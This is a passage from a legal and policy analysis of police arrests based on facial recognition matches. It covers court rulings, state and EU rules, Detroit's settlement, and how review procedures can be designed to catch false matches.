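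Levy called the ACLU's arguments compelling but did not decide whether they were right, because Woodruff's side had told her in court that it was not adopting them, and a judge generally may not rule on an argument that only an outside group has made. Levy added in a footnote that Oliver would probably have had qualified immunity anyway, because nobody had cited an earlier case that would have warned her. Levy found the arrest "troubling for many reasons" but Woodruff's own arguments "not viable under current law".

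*Woodruff* therefore shows that a lawsuit over an arrest based on a match and a lineup can fail if nobody argues that the match spoiled the lineup. It would be a mistake to cite it as a ruling that the two together are enough for an arrest. Detroit was no longer a defendant, so the judge did not have to decide whether the city's training or policies were to blame.

The case is also relevant to the idea that police can arrest first and check afterwards. When Oliver saw Woodruff in custody, she realised at once that she had the wrong person. She told her superior, who instructed her to ask about an alibi without pressing too hard. She tried to reach the prosecutor but could not, and she told the magistrate, who said that only the prosecutor or a judge could dismiss the warrant and released Woodruff on a $100,000 bond. The charges lasted another 19 days, even though the detective was convinced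 that Woodruff was innocent.

### Two judges in one circuit

*Osorio* and *Woodruff* are consistent with each other. Osorio alleges that the match was the only evidence, and the judge thought the warrant request had probably misled the court. The detective in Woodruff's case also had a witness, and Woodruff could not show that the detective had left out anything important on purpose.

The judges seem to differ on immunity. Levy thought an officer needed a warning from an earlier case about face recognition to lose immunity, but Meredith let the claim go ahead without one from a higher court. The two views could be reconciled because the duty not to mislead a judge was clearly established long before anyone applied it to this software. If that is the basis for denying Kilmer immunity, the decision may not help someone whose detective described the match honestly.

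The Killinger case in Nevada is harder to reconcile with the others. The officer made an arrest based on a casino's "100% match", despite holding documents that pointed to another identity. According to the complaint, as quoted by Biometric Update, he testified that such an arrest required corroboration and that "there was none". The judge still gave him immunity for the arrest. He had not misled a judge, because he had not asked for a warrant. Immunity depends on which mistakes earlier courts have condemned, and they have had much longer to condemn false warrant requests than arrests like this one. An officer may therefore be safer from a lawsuit if he never goes to a judge, which would be odd.

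*Osorio* may change this. Levy cited a Sixth Circuit case that lets judges consider rulings by lower courts in the circuit when deciding whether a right was clearly established. A detective in Kentucky or Michigan who arrests someone on a match alone in 2027 will find it harder to claim that nobody had warned him. A single trial judge's ruling is still a weak basis for finding that the right was clearly established, and a decision by the appeals court would settle far more.

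The law is somewhat more favourable to people like Angela Lipps in the Eighth Circuit, which includes North Dakota. In *Kuehl v. Burtis* (1999), its appeals court denied an officer immunity because he had ignored plain evidence of innocence. The court wrote that officers lack probable cause if a little more checking would have cleared the suspect. Woodruff's lawyers relied on that sentence, but Levy noted that the Sixth Circuit had not adopted it. *Kuehl* involved an arrest without a warrant, while Lipps was arrested on a warrant, so a court may not extend the ruling to her case. If a court does, the bank records that cleared her will be important evidence.

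### State v. Tolbert

An Ohio murder case raises the same question about a search warrant. On the evening of 14 February 2024, someone robbed and shot a man in Cleveland, who walked home and died in his apartment. According to the ACLU of Ohio's *State v. Tolbert (amicus)* (2025), a camera had recorded the killing, but not clearly enough for police to identify anyone. Software from Clearview AI led them to Qeyeon Tolbert. They obtained a warrant, searched his home and found a gun that they said was the murder weapon.

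The warrant request did not mention face recognition. In January 2025, Judge Richard McMonagle threw out the evidence from the search. Biometric Update's *Judge throws out Clearview facial recognition match in US murder case* reports that he compared the match to information from an anonymous informant, which is not enough for probable cause by itself. Prosecutors appealed, and Biometric Update's *Ohio case could redefine legal standards for police use of facial recognition* explains that this left open how far other Ohio courts would follow him. The ACLU of Ohio still listed the appeal as active in December 2025. In June 2026, Hoodline's *Cleveland Cops Go All In on Face Scans* reported that defence lawyers and advocacy groups thought the case could force police to disclose more clearly when they use face recognition.

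The comparison with an informant is only partly fair, because software has no grudge against the suspect and testers can measure how often it is wrong, which nobody can do for a stranger who writes one letter. But in *Gates*, police could usefully corroborate the letter by watching whether the couple made the journey it predicted. A face match indicates only that the suspect looks like the person in the picture. A detective who confirms the resemblance has not corroborated the match, because a false match could also pass that check.

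If the gun really was the murder weapon, the software may have found the killer. But that doesn't make the warrant valid, because judges assess a warrant by what police knew before the search. Otherwise, finding evidence would justify any search. Under this rule, a murderer could go free because police left a paragraph out of a warrant application. Police could have avoided that risk by telling the judge about the match and looking for more evidence first.

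Woodruff also could never have used Tolbert's remedy, the exclusion of evidence that police obtained unlawfully. Exclusion helps defendants when police have found evidence against them. An innocent person usually has no such evidence and can only sue, and must then overcome qualified immunity.

### If a dog's alert is enough

The strongest precedent for trusting a machine is *Florida v. Harris* (2013), a case about a drug-detection dog. During a traffic stop, an officer's dog signalled that it smelled drugs at the door handle of a truck. The officer searched the truck and found ingredients for making methamphetamine. Florida's highest court required records of how often the dog had been wrong in the field, but the US Supreme Court unanimously rejected that requirement as too rigid. If a genuine organisation has tested and certified a dog in controlled conditions, a court can presume that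 the dog's alert gives probable cause for a search, unless the defendant produces evidence to the contrary.

There was less evidence of Aldo's accuracy than there is for good face recognition software. He had completed a 120-hour course and practised every week, but his certificate had expired, and the law did not require him to have one. He had not been trained to detect the ingredients that the officer found, and when he alerted to the same driver's truck a second time, the officer found nothing of interest. NIST has tested leading face recognition algorithms on millions of photographs. Someone who accepts a dog's alert can fairly ask why a court should reject an algorithm's match.

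One answer is the number of candidates. *Harris* concerned a single car that an officer had already stopped. Suppose one in ten of the cars police stop for a sniff contains drugs, and a dog alerts to 90% of those and to 5% of clean cars. An alert would then be right about 67% of the time (0.09/0.135). If police instead led the same dog past a million cars to find the one a smuggler had used, it would alert to about 50,000 clean ones. The alert in *Harris* is therefore more like a match among ten warehouse employees than a match among millions of licence photographs.

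The alert is also used to justify a search rather than an arrest. Searching a car usually shows within minutes whether it contains drugs, and if there are none, the driver can leave. An arrest based on a score puts someone in jail without showing whether he was the man in the video.

The Court's reason for preferring controlled tests is also weaker for face matches. When a dog alerts and police find nothing, the dog may have smelled drugs that were there earlier, so field records can understate its accuracy. Face matches do not have this problem, since the man in the picture either is the suspect or is not. Controlled tests of face matching can mislead, however, because they often use much better photographs than police have.

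*Harris* helps those who defend using the score, because it suggests that a court could accept a tested system's result without a perfect record or a separate investigation each time. But the defendant must have a chance to challenge the test, including whether it resembled the conditions in his case. Police who rely on *Harris* would have to disclose the threshold, the quality of the picture and the size of the gallery.

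### DNA hits

A DNA database hit is the closest analogy, since it also comes from comparing a trace with many people's records. In *Maryland v. King* (2013), police took a DNA sample from Alonzo King after arresting him for assault, and it matched DNA from an unsolved 2003 rape. A grand jury indicted him on the forensic evidence. Police then obtained a warrant for a second sample, which also matched. The Supreme Court upheld the collection of the first sample and did not have to decide whether the match established probable cause, but no justice suggested that police had also needed a witness.

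The chance that an unrelated person shares a full modern DNA profile can be far below one in a billion. Scientists can estimate that chance because they know how common each part of the profile is in the population. Nobody can calculate the rarity of a face this way, and the measured error rate of facial recognition software is also unreliable when the picture is blurred.

DNA hits have still led to wrongful arrests. In 1999, British police charged Raymond Easton with a burglary about 200 miles from his home. His DNA matched at six points, and the odds of a chance match were one in 37 million, but he had advanced Parkinson's disease and could barely walk. A test at ten points cleared him. The database held roughly 700,000 people, so a search for a culprit who was not in it would match an innocent person about 2% of the time (700,000/37,000,000). Over thousands of searches, such a mistake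 was bound to happen.

In 2012, police in California arrested Lukis Anderson for murder because his DNA was on the victim's fingernails. He had been in hospital at the time of the killing, and the paramedics who treated him had later attended the victim and apparently carried his DNA with them. The match was correct, but Anderson was innocent, and he spent more than five months in jail.

Police can correct a coincidental DNA match by testing more of the DNA, which gives them new information about the same trace. An examiner who looks again at a blurred face gets no new information. The DNA cases therefore support arresting on a database match when the chance of a coincidence is tiny and known, and when a better test is available soon afterwards. A face match from a shop camera seldom meets either condition. The Easton and Anderson cases also show why an alibi matters even when both conditions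 are met.

### An alert that nobody checked

The plate-reader case supports the opposite conclusion. Late one evening in March 2009, a camera on a San Francisco police car misread a 3 on Denise Green's number plate as a 7 and reported her car as stolen. The plate with the 7 belonged to a grey truck, and she was driving a burgundy Lexus. The officers with the camera could not read her plate in the dark, so they radioed the alert to colleagues. A sergeant stopped behind her at a red light but did not compare her plate with the one in the alert. Officers then ordered her out at gunpoint, made her kneel and handcuffed her.

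The trial judge ruled for the police, but the Ninth Circuit federal appeals court reversed in *Green v. City and County of San Francisco* (2014). It held that a jury could find that the police had lacked even reasonable suspicion, a lower standard than probable cause that is enough for a brief stop. The department knew that its plate readers sometimes made mistakes and trained officers to verify an alert before stopping anyone. The court also denied the sergeant qualified immunity.

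If an unverified alert may not justify a roadside stop, it seems unlikely to justify jail. But the court did not set an error rate above which police must verify an alert, and it left a jury to decide whether the stop was lawful.

Human review of a face recognition match is a weaker safeguard than the check San Francisco's officers skipped, although defenders of the software can present the two as equivalent. A person can read a number plate reliably and easily tell a grey truck from a burgundy Lexus, so looking at the car exposes an automated plate reader's mistakes. But a person comparing two similar faces often repeats the software's mistake. For face recognition, the equivalent of reading Denise Green's plate would be checking where the suspect had been.

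Courts have been more forgiving when the mistake was in a record. In *Herring v. United States* (2009), police arrested a man on a warrant that had been withdrawn five months earlier but was still in a computer database. The Supreme Court allowed the drugs and gun they found on him as evidence because the mistake was isolated negligence rather than a systemic error. Ferguson (2021) distinguishes isolated from recurring errors in applying the Fourth Amendment to face recognition. The distinction matters because software that wrongly matches two people once will probably do so again, and higher false match rates for some groups are recurring errors. A department that knows this and keeps making arrests based on the software's matches would have trouble arguing that the next mistake was isolated.

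### A high score that police disclose in full

None of these rulings involved the kind of match that would best support an arrest. The pictures in *Woodruff* and *Tolbert* were poor, and no court heard evidence of a measured false match rate for images like them. A detective could one day request a warrant based on a match made with a clear picture, a small gallery and a tested threshold, and tell the judge all of this, including that there is no other evidence.

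Under *Osorio*, a judge should refuse, because the match would still be uncorroborated. Under *Harris*, the judge could reply that a tested system deserves a presumption of reliability and that the Supreme Court dislikes rigid rules about what evidence police must have. I expect the warehouse thief with nine colleagues to lose that argument and the stranger picked from millions of licence photographs to win it, but no appeals court has made that distinction for face recognition.

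Judges can draw this distinction only if they hear about the software. Fan (2025) proposes updating the standard for arrests that begin with a match in a large database, and giving defendants notice and disclosure before trial so that they can challenge the match. Until an appeals court rules, judges could disagree about whether the same match justifies an arrest or gives the arrested person grounds to sue.

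## Laws and police policies that require more than a match

Legislators and police departments can require more before an arrest than the Constitution does, and they don't have to wait for an appeals court to rule. Peterson and colleagues report that some American cities ban police use of facial recognition, while others have no clear rules. Where rules exist, they differ mainly in what police need besides a match to make an arrest.

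The table applies five kinds of rule to three situations. "Allowed" means only that the rule does not forbid the arrest; police still need probable cause.

| Rule | Police have only the match | An officer also thinks the photographs look alike | A witness also picks the suspect from a lineup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning label | Left to the officer | Left to the officer | Left to the officer |
| A match may not be the "sole basis" | Forbidden | Unclear | Allowed |
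| Two trained people must confirm the match | Allowed if both agree | Allowed if both agree | Allowed if both agree |
| Police need independently obtained evidence | Forbidden | Probably forbidden | Unclear |
| Detroit's rules since 2024 | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |

The last column matters most in practice, because a witness picked the wrong person in more than half of the wrongful arrests the ACLU has counted.

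### Warning labels

A warning label tells officers that a match is only a lead and leaves the next step to them. The Orlando, Florida, police policy goes slightly further by telling officers to act on "the agency's own identity determination and not solely the results" of a search. But an officer can make that determination by comparing the two photographs and deciding that they show the same person.

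Right on Crime, a conservative criminal justice reform group, describes how Orlando police accused Beau Burgess of fraud and theft at a hotel. A body camera had filmed the culprit when police gave him a trespass warning. Officers ran a face search, relied on a decades-old arrest photograph of Burgess, and put him in a photo lineup, where a hotel employee picked him. Burgess had a timecard showing that he was at work 70 miles away at the time. Officers in another county arrested him anyway, and the state attorney eventually dropped the case.

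The Orlando police denied using facial recognition, but an internal investigation later found that they had. They could still argue that they followed the policy, because they had a witness as well as a match.

### "Sole basis" laws

Some states require more than a match by law, which is harder for police to ignore than a department's own policy. In Washington State, police may not use a match as "the sole basis to establish probable cause in a criminal investigation". Colorado and Alabama have similar laws, and in Maine a match does not establish probable cause without other evidence.

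These laws barely specify what the other evidence must be. Washington lets police combine a match with any lawfully obtained evidence, which includes a witness's choice from a lineup built around a lookalike. In the earlier example, such a choice raised the chance that the suspect was the culprit only from 31% to 38%. That choice would satisfy a sole-basis law, although a court might still find that the police lacked probable cause.

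New Jersey may soon limit the use of face matches in arrest warrants. ID Tech reported in November 2026 that a committee there had advanced a bill to do so. The bill appears to be A5423, which The Jersey Vindicator lists as opposing the use of the technology as the "sole basis" of probable cause for an arrest warrant. *License Plate Tracking and Police AI* (Migueis, 2026) reports that legislators took up the issue in October alongside bills on deepfakes, plate readers and police reports written by AI.

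If the bill covers only warrants, it would not have helped Jason Killinger, whom a Reno officer arrested without one. A New York bill is broader on this point. According to the New York State Assembly's *A01447 Summary*, it would prohibit using a match as the "sole factor" in deciding whether there is probable cause to arrest someone or take them into custody. But it has made little progress, and the New York State Senate's *Assembly Bill A519* (2023) shows that legislators have introduced versions of it in four successive sessions, starting in 2019–2020.

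Another New Jersey bill, A-759, would have the attorney general study the technology and then recommend a statewide policy. Janoski (2026), in *NJ lawmakers want safeguards for police use of AI, facial recognition software*, reports that the study would cover which products are available to police, how accurate they are and how departments use them. It could supply figures that police rarely publish, such as how many matches turned out to be wrong, but only if it examines real searches as well as the manufacturers' test results. The state does not need those figures to forbid arrests based on a match alone, so it could pass both bills.

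### Human review in the EU

The European Union's 2024 AI Act has more detailed requirements for human review. Article 14(5) covers remote biometric systems, such as face recognition software that searches for an unknown person. Nobody may act on an identification by such a system until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

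Separate review is an improvement on what happened in Michigan, where the second reviewer received a report that already presented Robert Williams as the lead. But the same lookalike can fool both reviewers. In the earlier example, one examiner's approval raised the chance that a match was right from 31% to 43%. Approval from a second, equally accurate examiner whose mistakes were unrelated to the first's would raise it to about 57%. A real second examiner's approval would raise it less, because both examiners would be looking at the same two pictures.

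The article also exempts law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum from the two-person requirement where EU or national law considers it "disproportionate". A country can therefore drop the second reviewer for police searches, which are the most likely to put an innocent person in jail.

Article 26(10) covers searches of recorded images for a suspect. Police generally need authorisation from a court or a similar authority within 48 hours at the latest. They do not need it to first identify a potential suspect if they base the search on objective facts directly linked to the crime. A typical search for an unknown thief would probably fall under this exception. Even then, police may not make a decision with an adverse legal effect "based solely on the output" of the system.

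An arrest is presumably such a decision, but police could argue that it doesn't rest solely on the software if an officer has compared the faces and agreed with the match. The EU's Court of Justice was sceptical of a similar argument in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, holding that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. A court could treat an arrest the same way if the officer merely approved the match. However, that case concerned data protection law, and judges may not read the AI Act the same way.

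Both articles were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has agreed to postpone the rules on high-risk systems, to 2 December 2027 for police facial recognition. A separate ban on adverse decisions based solely on the output of live facial recognition in public places has applied since February 2025. For other searches, police must meanwhile follow the national laws that implement a 2016 EU directive on police data. The directive forbids harmful decisions based solely on automated processing unless a law authorises them and provides safeguards, which must include the right to have a person intervene.

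### Policy in the UK

British police use facial recognition under general laws on policing, human rights, equality and data protection. For most arrests without a warrant, an officer in England and Wales needs reasonable grounds to suspect someone of an offence and to believe that the arrest is necessary. This standard is usually considered lower than probable cause, so a match could justify an arrest more easily than in the United States.

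Home Office policy requires police to look for corroboration before they act on a match from a search of the Police National Database. This requirement is weak because an officer who looks and finds none has still complied, and it is not clear that the officer must then let the suspect go.

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 also restricts significant decisions that police take without "meaningful human involvement". An officer can approve a match in seconds, so the strength of this restriction will depend heavily on how much involvement counts as meaningful.

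From December 2025 to February 2026, the government consulted on a legal framework for police use of facial recognition and similar technologies. A more specific law may follow, and it could require police to look for corroboration before making an arrest.

### Independently obtained evidence

Maryland, where police wrongly arrested Alonzo Sawyer, has one of the strictest state laws. Since October 2024, police there may use a match to help establish probable cause only if they also have "independently obtained evidence". The law also limits searches to a list of mostly serious crimes and bars prosecutors from presenting a match as evidence at trial.

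"Independently obtained" evidence can mean evidence that police would have found without the match, or evidence whose content the match could not have influenced. Almost nothing that police find after a match meets the first definition, because they would not have requested a suspect's phone records, for example, if the software had not returned his face. Those records meet the second definition because the match cannot change what they show, but a lineup may not, because a witness can mistake a lookalike found by the software for the culprit. Maryland's law does not distinguish between these meanings, so police can argue that a witness is independent of the software.

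Two versions of a 2026 Florida bill, HB 875 and SB 1202, would have barred police from putting a suspect in a lineup after a match unless they had a basis "independent of the use of facial recognition technology" for believing that the suspect had committed the crime. Robert Dillon would probably have stayed free under this rule, because the police apparently had nothing but the match when they showed his photograph to the restaurant's manager. The lineup rule would not by itself have stopped an officer from skipping the lineup and relying on his own comparison of the pictures. According to Right on Crime, neither version received a hearing.

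### Disclosure to the judge and the defence

Even a strict evidence rule is of little use if nobody outside the police knows about the match. Washington's law requires agencies to tell defendants about their use of facial recognition "in a timely manner prior to trial". Maryland's law also entitles the defence to learn which systems and databases police searched.

This often comes too late, because the defendant has already been arrested and most criminal cases in the United States end without a trial. An ACLU lawyer told Fortune (2024) that people charged based on a face match and a lineup are often under heavy pressure to plead guilty. A defendant who pleads guilty early may never see the evidence that the match was weak.

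Courts also disagree about how much the defence should receive. In *State v. Arteaga* (2023), a New Jersey appeals court ordered prosecutors to hand over 13 categories of information about a face search. The state's highest court has since rejected a "mechanical application" of that list, The Jersey Vindicator reports. Judges must now decide case by case, although defendants should generally get basic information about the system. This spares prosecutors from collecting irrelevant documents, but a defence lawyer who knows little about the software may not know what to ask for.

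Under an unusual 2022 Virginia law, a match "shall not be included in an affidavit to establish probable cause" for a warrant. This prevents a judge from giving a high score too much weight, but also makes a weak case harder to recognise. A detective can write that a witness picked the suspect from six photographs without revealing that the lineup followed a face search. It would be better to tell the judge about the match but require the other evidence to establish probable cause on its own.

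### Detroit's settlement with Williams

Detroit's rules combine all these approaches. The full terms are in the *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal With Prejudice* (2024), in which the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan ended the lawsuit over Williams's arrest.

The most important rule bars police from arresting someone based only on a match, or on a match plus a lineup. They must also have "additional independent reliable evidence", such as phone data or DNA. Two commanders must approve the arrest or the warrant request in writing. An officer's opinion that the suspect looks like the man in a video does not count, because police may ask only someone who knows the person well, such as a parent or close friend, to confirm an identity from video.

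The lineup rules address mistakes from earlier cases:

- A supervisor must first make sure that reliable evidence independent of the match links the suspect to the crime.
- Only someone who saw the culprit in person may view the lineup. The security contractor who picked Williams had seen only the video.
- The suspect's photograph must date from around the time of the crime and may not come from the face search. Porcha Woodruff's was eight years old.
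- An officer who does not know which person is the suspect shows the photographs one at a time, and police record the procedure if possible.
- Nobody may tell the witness that police used facial recognition.

Police may request a search only for violent crimes and the most serious home invasions, so a shoplifting case like Williams's no longer qualifies. The examiner must reject unsuitable images and search arrest photographs first, and needs a supervisor's approval to search Michigan's much larger database. Another examiner and a supervisor must then agree with any lead.

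Every warrant request must include a report on the search, so the judge learns about the main weaknesses of the match. The report contains the original picture and any edits, and lists anything that could make the result less reliable, such as shadow or a covered face. It also includes a warning that a result "will always be false" if the culprit's photograph is not in the database.

The rules still have gaps. The report must list how many other photographs of the suspect the database contains, but the rules do not require it to state whether the search returned them. In the Williams case, the software's failure to return his newer licence photograph was an important sign of error. The form also has no field for the score. It lists fingerprints, DNA and phone records as possible evidence, but it also has boxes for "Witness Statements" and "Other". A commander who wanted to approve a weak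 case could accept a vague statement, because the rules do not define "reliable".

New detectives, sergeants and lieutenants must take training, and all sworn officers must take it every year. Detectives in units that use the technology had a year to complete a course taught by a trained examiner. The course covers how a search works, how poor pictures reduce accuracy, and the software's higher error rates for people with darker skin. The required topics do not include practice with false matches.

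The settlement also required police to audit, within 180 days, arrests and warrants that followed a face search lead between February 2017 and August 2023. If they found a case that rested only on a match, or only on a match and a lineup, they had to notify the prosecutor, but they did not have to tell the person arrested or publish the results. Someone who pleaded guilty after a false match would therefore depend on a prosecutor to reopen the case.

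Breaking Detroit's face recognition policy counts as major misconduct, and an officer can be fired for it. Until June 2028, the court can enforce the settlement and the city may not weaken these protections. After that, the police could change them with the approval of the Board of Police Commissioners, which oversees the department.

### Nine searches in 2025

Detroit police have almost stopped using facial recognition. They ran 136 searches in 2021, 100 in 2023, 28 in 2024 and nine in 2025, according to Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police*. The nine searches in 2025 included three for murders, three for aggravated assaults and two for robberies, and only one of the nine produced a lead.

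The settlement can explain only part of this fall, because it took effect at the end of June 2024. Police chief James White had announced new rules in August 2023, after Woodruff sued. From then on, according to Fortune, police needed evidence independent of the technology that a suspect had the "means, ability and opportunity" to commit the crime. Bad publicity may have discouraged detectives from using face searches. Detroit also had fewer violent crimes to solve, but homicides fell by only about a third between 2021 and 2024, while face searches fell by about four fifths.

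The limit to serious crimes doesn't explain the drop well either, because Detroit had already adopted a similar limit in 2019 and searches peaked two years later. It seems more likely that detectives lost interest once a match no longer offered a quick route to a warrant. If they needed phone records or DNA anyway, a search saved them less work. This would suggest that some earlier searches had substituted for investigation, but nobody has published interviews or case files that would confirm it.

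The figures also do not show that the new rules prevent wrongful arrests. If one search in 100 led to a wrongful arrest under the old rules, nine searches would be expected to produce 0.09 wrongful arrests. A year without one would therefore be normal even if the new rules had no effect. The figures do show that people in Detroit now face this risk much less often, because police search so rarely.

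The Board of Police Commissioners publishes the number of searches and leads, but not how many crimes went unsolved because a detective did not run a search. Nine searches, which produced one lead, are too few to judge the technology, since the true share of searches that produce a lead could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to nearly 50%. Victoria Camille, a member of the board, welcomed the decline and said that the technology should be a "last resort". That is reasonable if detectives solve these cases in other ways, but victims whose cases remain unsolved might disagree.

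All nine requests concerned Black males. Most Detroiters are Black, so nine cases cannot show that police chose them unfairly. But even under strict rules, the remaining risk of a false match falls on the group subjected to all three of Detroit's known wrongful arrests.

### Ben Green's objection

Ben Green, who reviewed 41 oversight policies, thinks rules like these can do harm. He distinguishes three approaches. Some policies restrict decisions made solely by an algorithm, some require that a person be able to overrule the algorithm, and some require that human involvement be "meaningful". The EU's "based solely on the output" rule takes the first approach. Washington State combines the other two by requiring that important decisions get "meaningful human review" from trained people who have the authority to change them.

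Green argues that human oversight of algorithms does not work because people are bad at catching an algorithm's mistakes. He says officials can still cite the oversight requirement to present a flawed tool as safe and use it where they otherwise could not. He would instead make agencies show, before they adopt an algorithm, that its use is appropriate and that the planned human oversight works in practice. The public or its representatives would then have to approve the algorithm.

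The experiments on face matching support the first step, at least for reviewers who see only two photographs. The second is harder to test, but the ACLU's position illustrates the problem. Its *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement (Williams v. City of Detroit)* (2024) calls any police use of the technology "deeply problematic", yet describes the negotiated policies as "best-in-the-nation practices". Another city could quote the second phrase to defend buying the software.

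A defender of Detroit's rules can reply that requiring independent evidence is different from requiring oversight. It is easier to enforce, because a judge can check whether the file contains a phone record or a fingerprint. A requirement to review a match carefully is almost impossible to enforce, because nobody can tell afterwards how carefully the reviewer looked. Requiring independent evidence also doesn't depend on anyone being good at comparing faces. If Detroit's rules had made the technology more acceptable to police, one would expect them to use it more, but they use it far less.

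This reply is convincing for Detroit, where a court can enforce the rules, but not for policies that only forbid relying "solely" on a match. The Washington Post found that most departments with usable records had arrested people without independent evidence, usually in violation of their own rules. Those departments had the reassuring policy that Green warns about, and it did not protect the people they arrested.

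The proof that Green demands before use should also cover how often the software matches the wrong person. Virginia requires the software its police use to find at least 98% of true matches in a NIST evaluation, with little variation between demographic groups, but that figure does not measure false matches. In the test of the UK police database, a setting that found 99% of true matches still produced frequent false matches for Black women.

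## How to design a check that catches false matches

A useful check distinguishes the culprit from an innocent lookalike. Looking at the same blurred picture again seldom does this. Police can add checks at each stage between the picture and the warrant, because different mistakes occur at each one.

### Before anyone sees a candidate

A minimum image quality prevents searches with pictures that lack the detail software or a person would need to tell lookalikes apart. An agency could have the software reject any face with fewer than 35 pixels between the eyes, which would have excluded the picture that led police to Robert Williams. A pixel count would not detect a hood like the one in Christopher Gatlin's case, so an examiner also has to check whether anything hides the face. The Federation of American Scientists writes that nobody could expect a reliable identification from the picture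 in Gatlin's case.

Police lose some leads under this rule because the only picture of a culprit is often a bad one. They can recover a few by getting the original video instead of photographing a screen. But the later checks are still necessary when the picture is good. In *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions*, 195 people watched short videos of a man in a corridor and then judged whether a photograph showed him. They were right about 82% of the time with the sharper videos and 78% with the blurrier ones.

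The next mistake is circular reasoning. An examiner who has seen a candidate with a mole may read a smudge in the probe image as a mole. In 2004 the FBI searched its database for a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings and wrongly identified Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. Several examiners agreed, and he spent two weeks in custody before Spanish police matched the print to someone else. An official inquiry found that circular reasoning had played a part. Partly in response, the FBI laboratory put more emphasis on a linear approach, according to *Biased and Biasing*.

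The best-known version of this approach is linear sequential unmasking. The examiner studies the probe image alone and writes down what she can see, such as the shape of an ear, and what she can't, before she looks at the candidates. According to *Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making*, the method also limits how far she may revise her notes afterwards and requires her to document any change. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* describes an expanded version that puts the least biasing, most objective and most relevant information first, so a face examiner would never need to hear about a candidate's criminal record.

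Writing the notes might take ten minutes per search. The evidence for sequential unmasking is mostly indirect. Experiments show that information about a suspect can bias examiners, but the corridor study recommends the method without having tested it. The method also suits examiners better than detectives. A detective can't check an alibi without knowing whose it is, and *Decision-making at the crime scene* says it is unclear how crime scene investigators could apply the method in practice.

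### Hiding the score until the examiner has decided

If the software shows its ranking, examiners may favour the face at the top, just as fingerprint examiners favoured the top print when Dror secretly shuffled their lists. An agency can prevent this by hiding the scores and shuffling the faces, but the examiner then has to give every face equal attention. Fingerprint examiners typically compare 10 to 20 candidates, according to *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment* (Gibb and Riemen, 2023). Equal attention is feasible for a list of that length but not for Michigan's lists of 243, so the agency has to shorten the list first with a strict threshold.

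Mueller and colleagues instead recommended that users always see the score. Both positions have merit. A high score is evidence, and an examiner who never sees it may reject a correct match. The agency can satisfy both by withholding the score from the examiner until she has recorded her opinion, then adding the score to the file for the detective and the judge.

The best reason to keep the examiner's judgement separate from the software's score is that people and software seem to make different mistakes. *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* compared people's judgements of how similar faces were with those of ten algorithms. For photographs of different people, the two tended to disagree, with an average correlation of −0.19. The test had only seven such pairs, so the exact figure is unreliable. But if the pattern holds, an examiner who hasn't seen the score can sometimes catch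 the software's false matches.

### Why two reviewers can amount to one

If two reviewers see the same high score, it can lead both of them to approve a false match. Suppose reviewers approve 90% of matches with a high score and 10% of matches with a low one, and half of all false matches have a high score. Out of 100 false matches, the first reviewer approves 50, of which 45 have a high score and 5 a low one. If the second reviewer's mistakes were unrelated to the first's, she would approve half of these, or 25. But she sees the same scores, so she approves 90% of the 45 and 10% of the 5, which makes 41. She therefore catches only 9 of the 50 false matches that the first reviewer approved, instead of 25.

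Hiding the score reduces this overlap but doesn't eliminate it, because some comparisons are hard for everyone. *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* reports a test in which examiners wrongly ruled out 8.8% of true matches. If their mistakes were unrelated, a second examiner would repeat about 8.8% of them, but the researchers estimated 19%. These mistakes were missed matches, and the overlap may be larger or smaller for false matches between lookalikes.

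The second reviewer should not know the first reviewer's answer. In *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence*, Scurich and Albright (2026) argue that reviewers who know the earlier answer tend to reinforce errors, and that laboratories should abandon reviews done this way. They report that the odds of two firearms examiners disagreeing were about five times higher when the second did not know the first's conclusion. The second examiner may not have been right in every disagreement, but a reviewer who almost never disagrees can't catch many mistakes.

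The corridor study found a smaller effect. Before participants saw the photograph, the researchers told them that someone exceptionally good with faces had judged it a match, judged it a non-match, or not seen it. When the photograph showed a different man, participants were right 83% of the time after hearing the correct verdict, 79% after hearing none and about 75% after hearing the wrong one. The difference between the last two figures could be due to chance. Participants who were better with faces were not detectably less likely to be misled.

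Blind review is easy to spoil. Gibb and Riemen, who describe how the Dutch national police search fingerprints, warn about examiners telling the reviewer that a case is easy, and ask whether a reviewer would dare to contradict a respected senior colleague. A computer system that sends the reviewer only the fingerprint images avoids both problems.

The system could also send the second reviewer several faces instead of one. *Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making* mentions evidence line-ups, in which an examiner must find the right item among foils. For a face match, some of the foils could be people who were in prison when the crime happened. If the reviewer picks one of them, the agency learns at once that she can't identify anyone reliably from that picture, which an ordinary database search never reveals.

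In *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition*, individual forensic examiners scored 91.0% on 20 difficult comparisons, and laboratories that answered as a group scored 97.4%. The score measures how well their ratings separated pairs of the same person from pairs of different people. Averaging the separate answers of two or three experts worked about as well as a group decision. An examiner needed 8.7 hours for the test, about 26 minutes per comparison. The pictures were good, so the gain from combining judgments may be smaller with stills from a shop camera.

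If a small department has only one examiner, she can judge the same faces again on another day. *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad* found that combining several decisions by one person improves face matching. A repeat judgment is still a weaker check than a second person's, because an examiner can make the same mistake twice. In the fingerprint test, examiners repeated about 30% of their own misses when they saw the same prints months later.

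### An officer who tries to prove the match wrong

A close enough lookalike can fool any number of blind reviewers, so someone has to check evidence other than the face. A department can give this job to an officer other than the detective who asked for the search, because that detective wants to solve the case and now has a suspect. The officer would assume that the suspect is innocent and look for evidence that would exist if that were true. In England and Wales, a code of practice already tells investigators to pursue reasonable lines of inquiry that point away from a suspect, but giving the job to a named officer makes it harder to neglect.

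In O'Brien's experiment, people became less biased after explaining why they might be wrong about a suspect, which supports having a second officer argue against the match. Nobody has tested this check on real face matches. It could also become a formality if the detective can ignore the objections, so the second officer needs the power to hold back the warrant request.

The investigator should always check the suspect's alibi, location and physical differences from the culprit. She can start with what the police already hold, such as newer photographs and records of height, scars and tattoos. Then she can ask the suspect, who may be glad to provide a timecard or bank statement. Phone location records are harder to get. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant for them, and a judge may not think a match alone justifies one.

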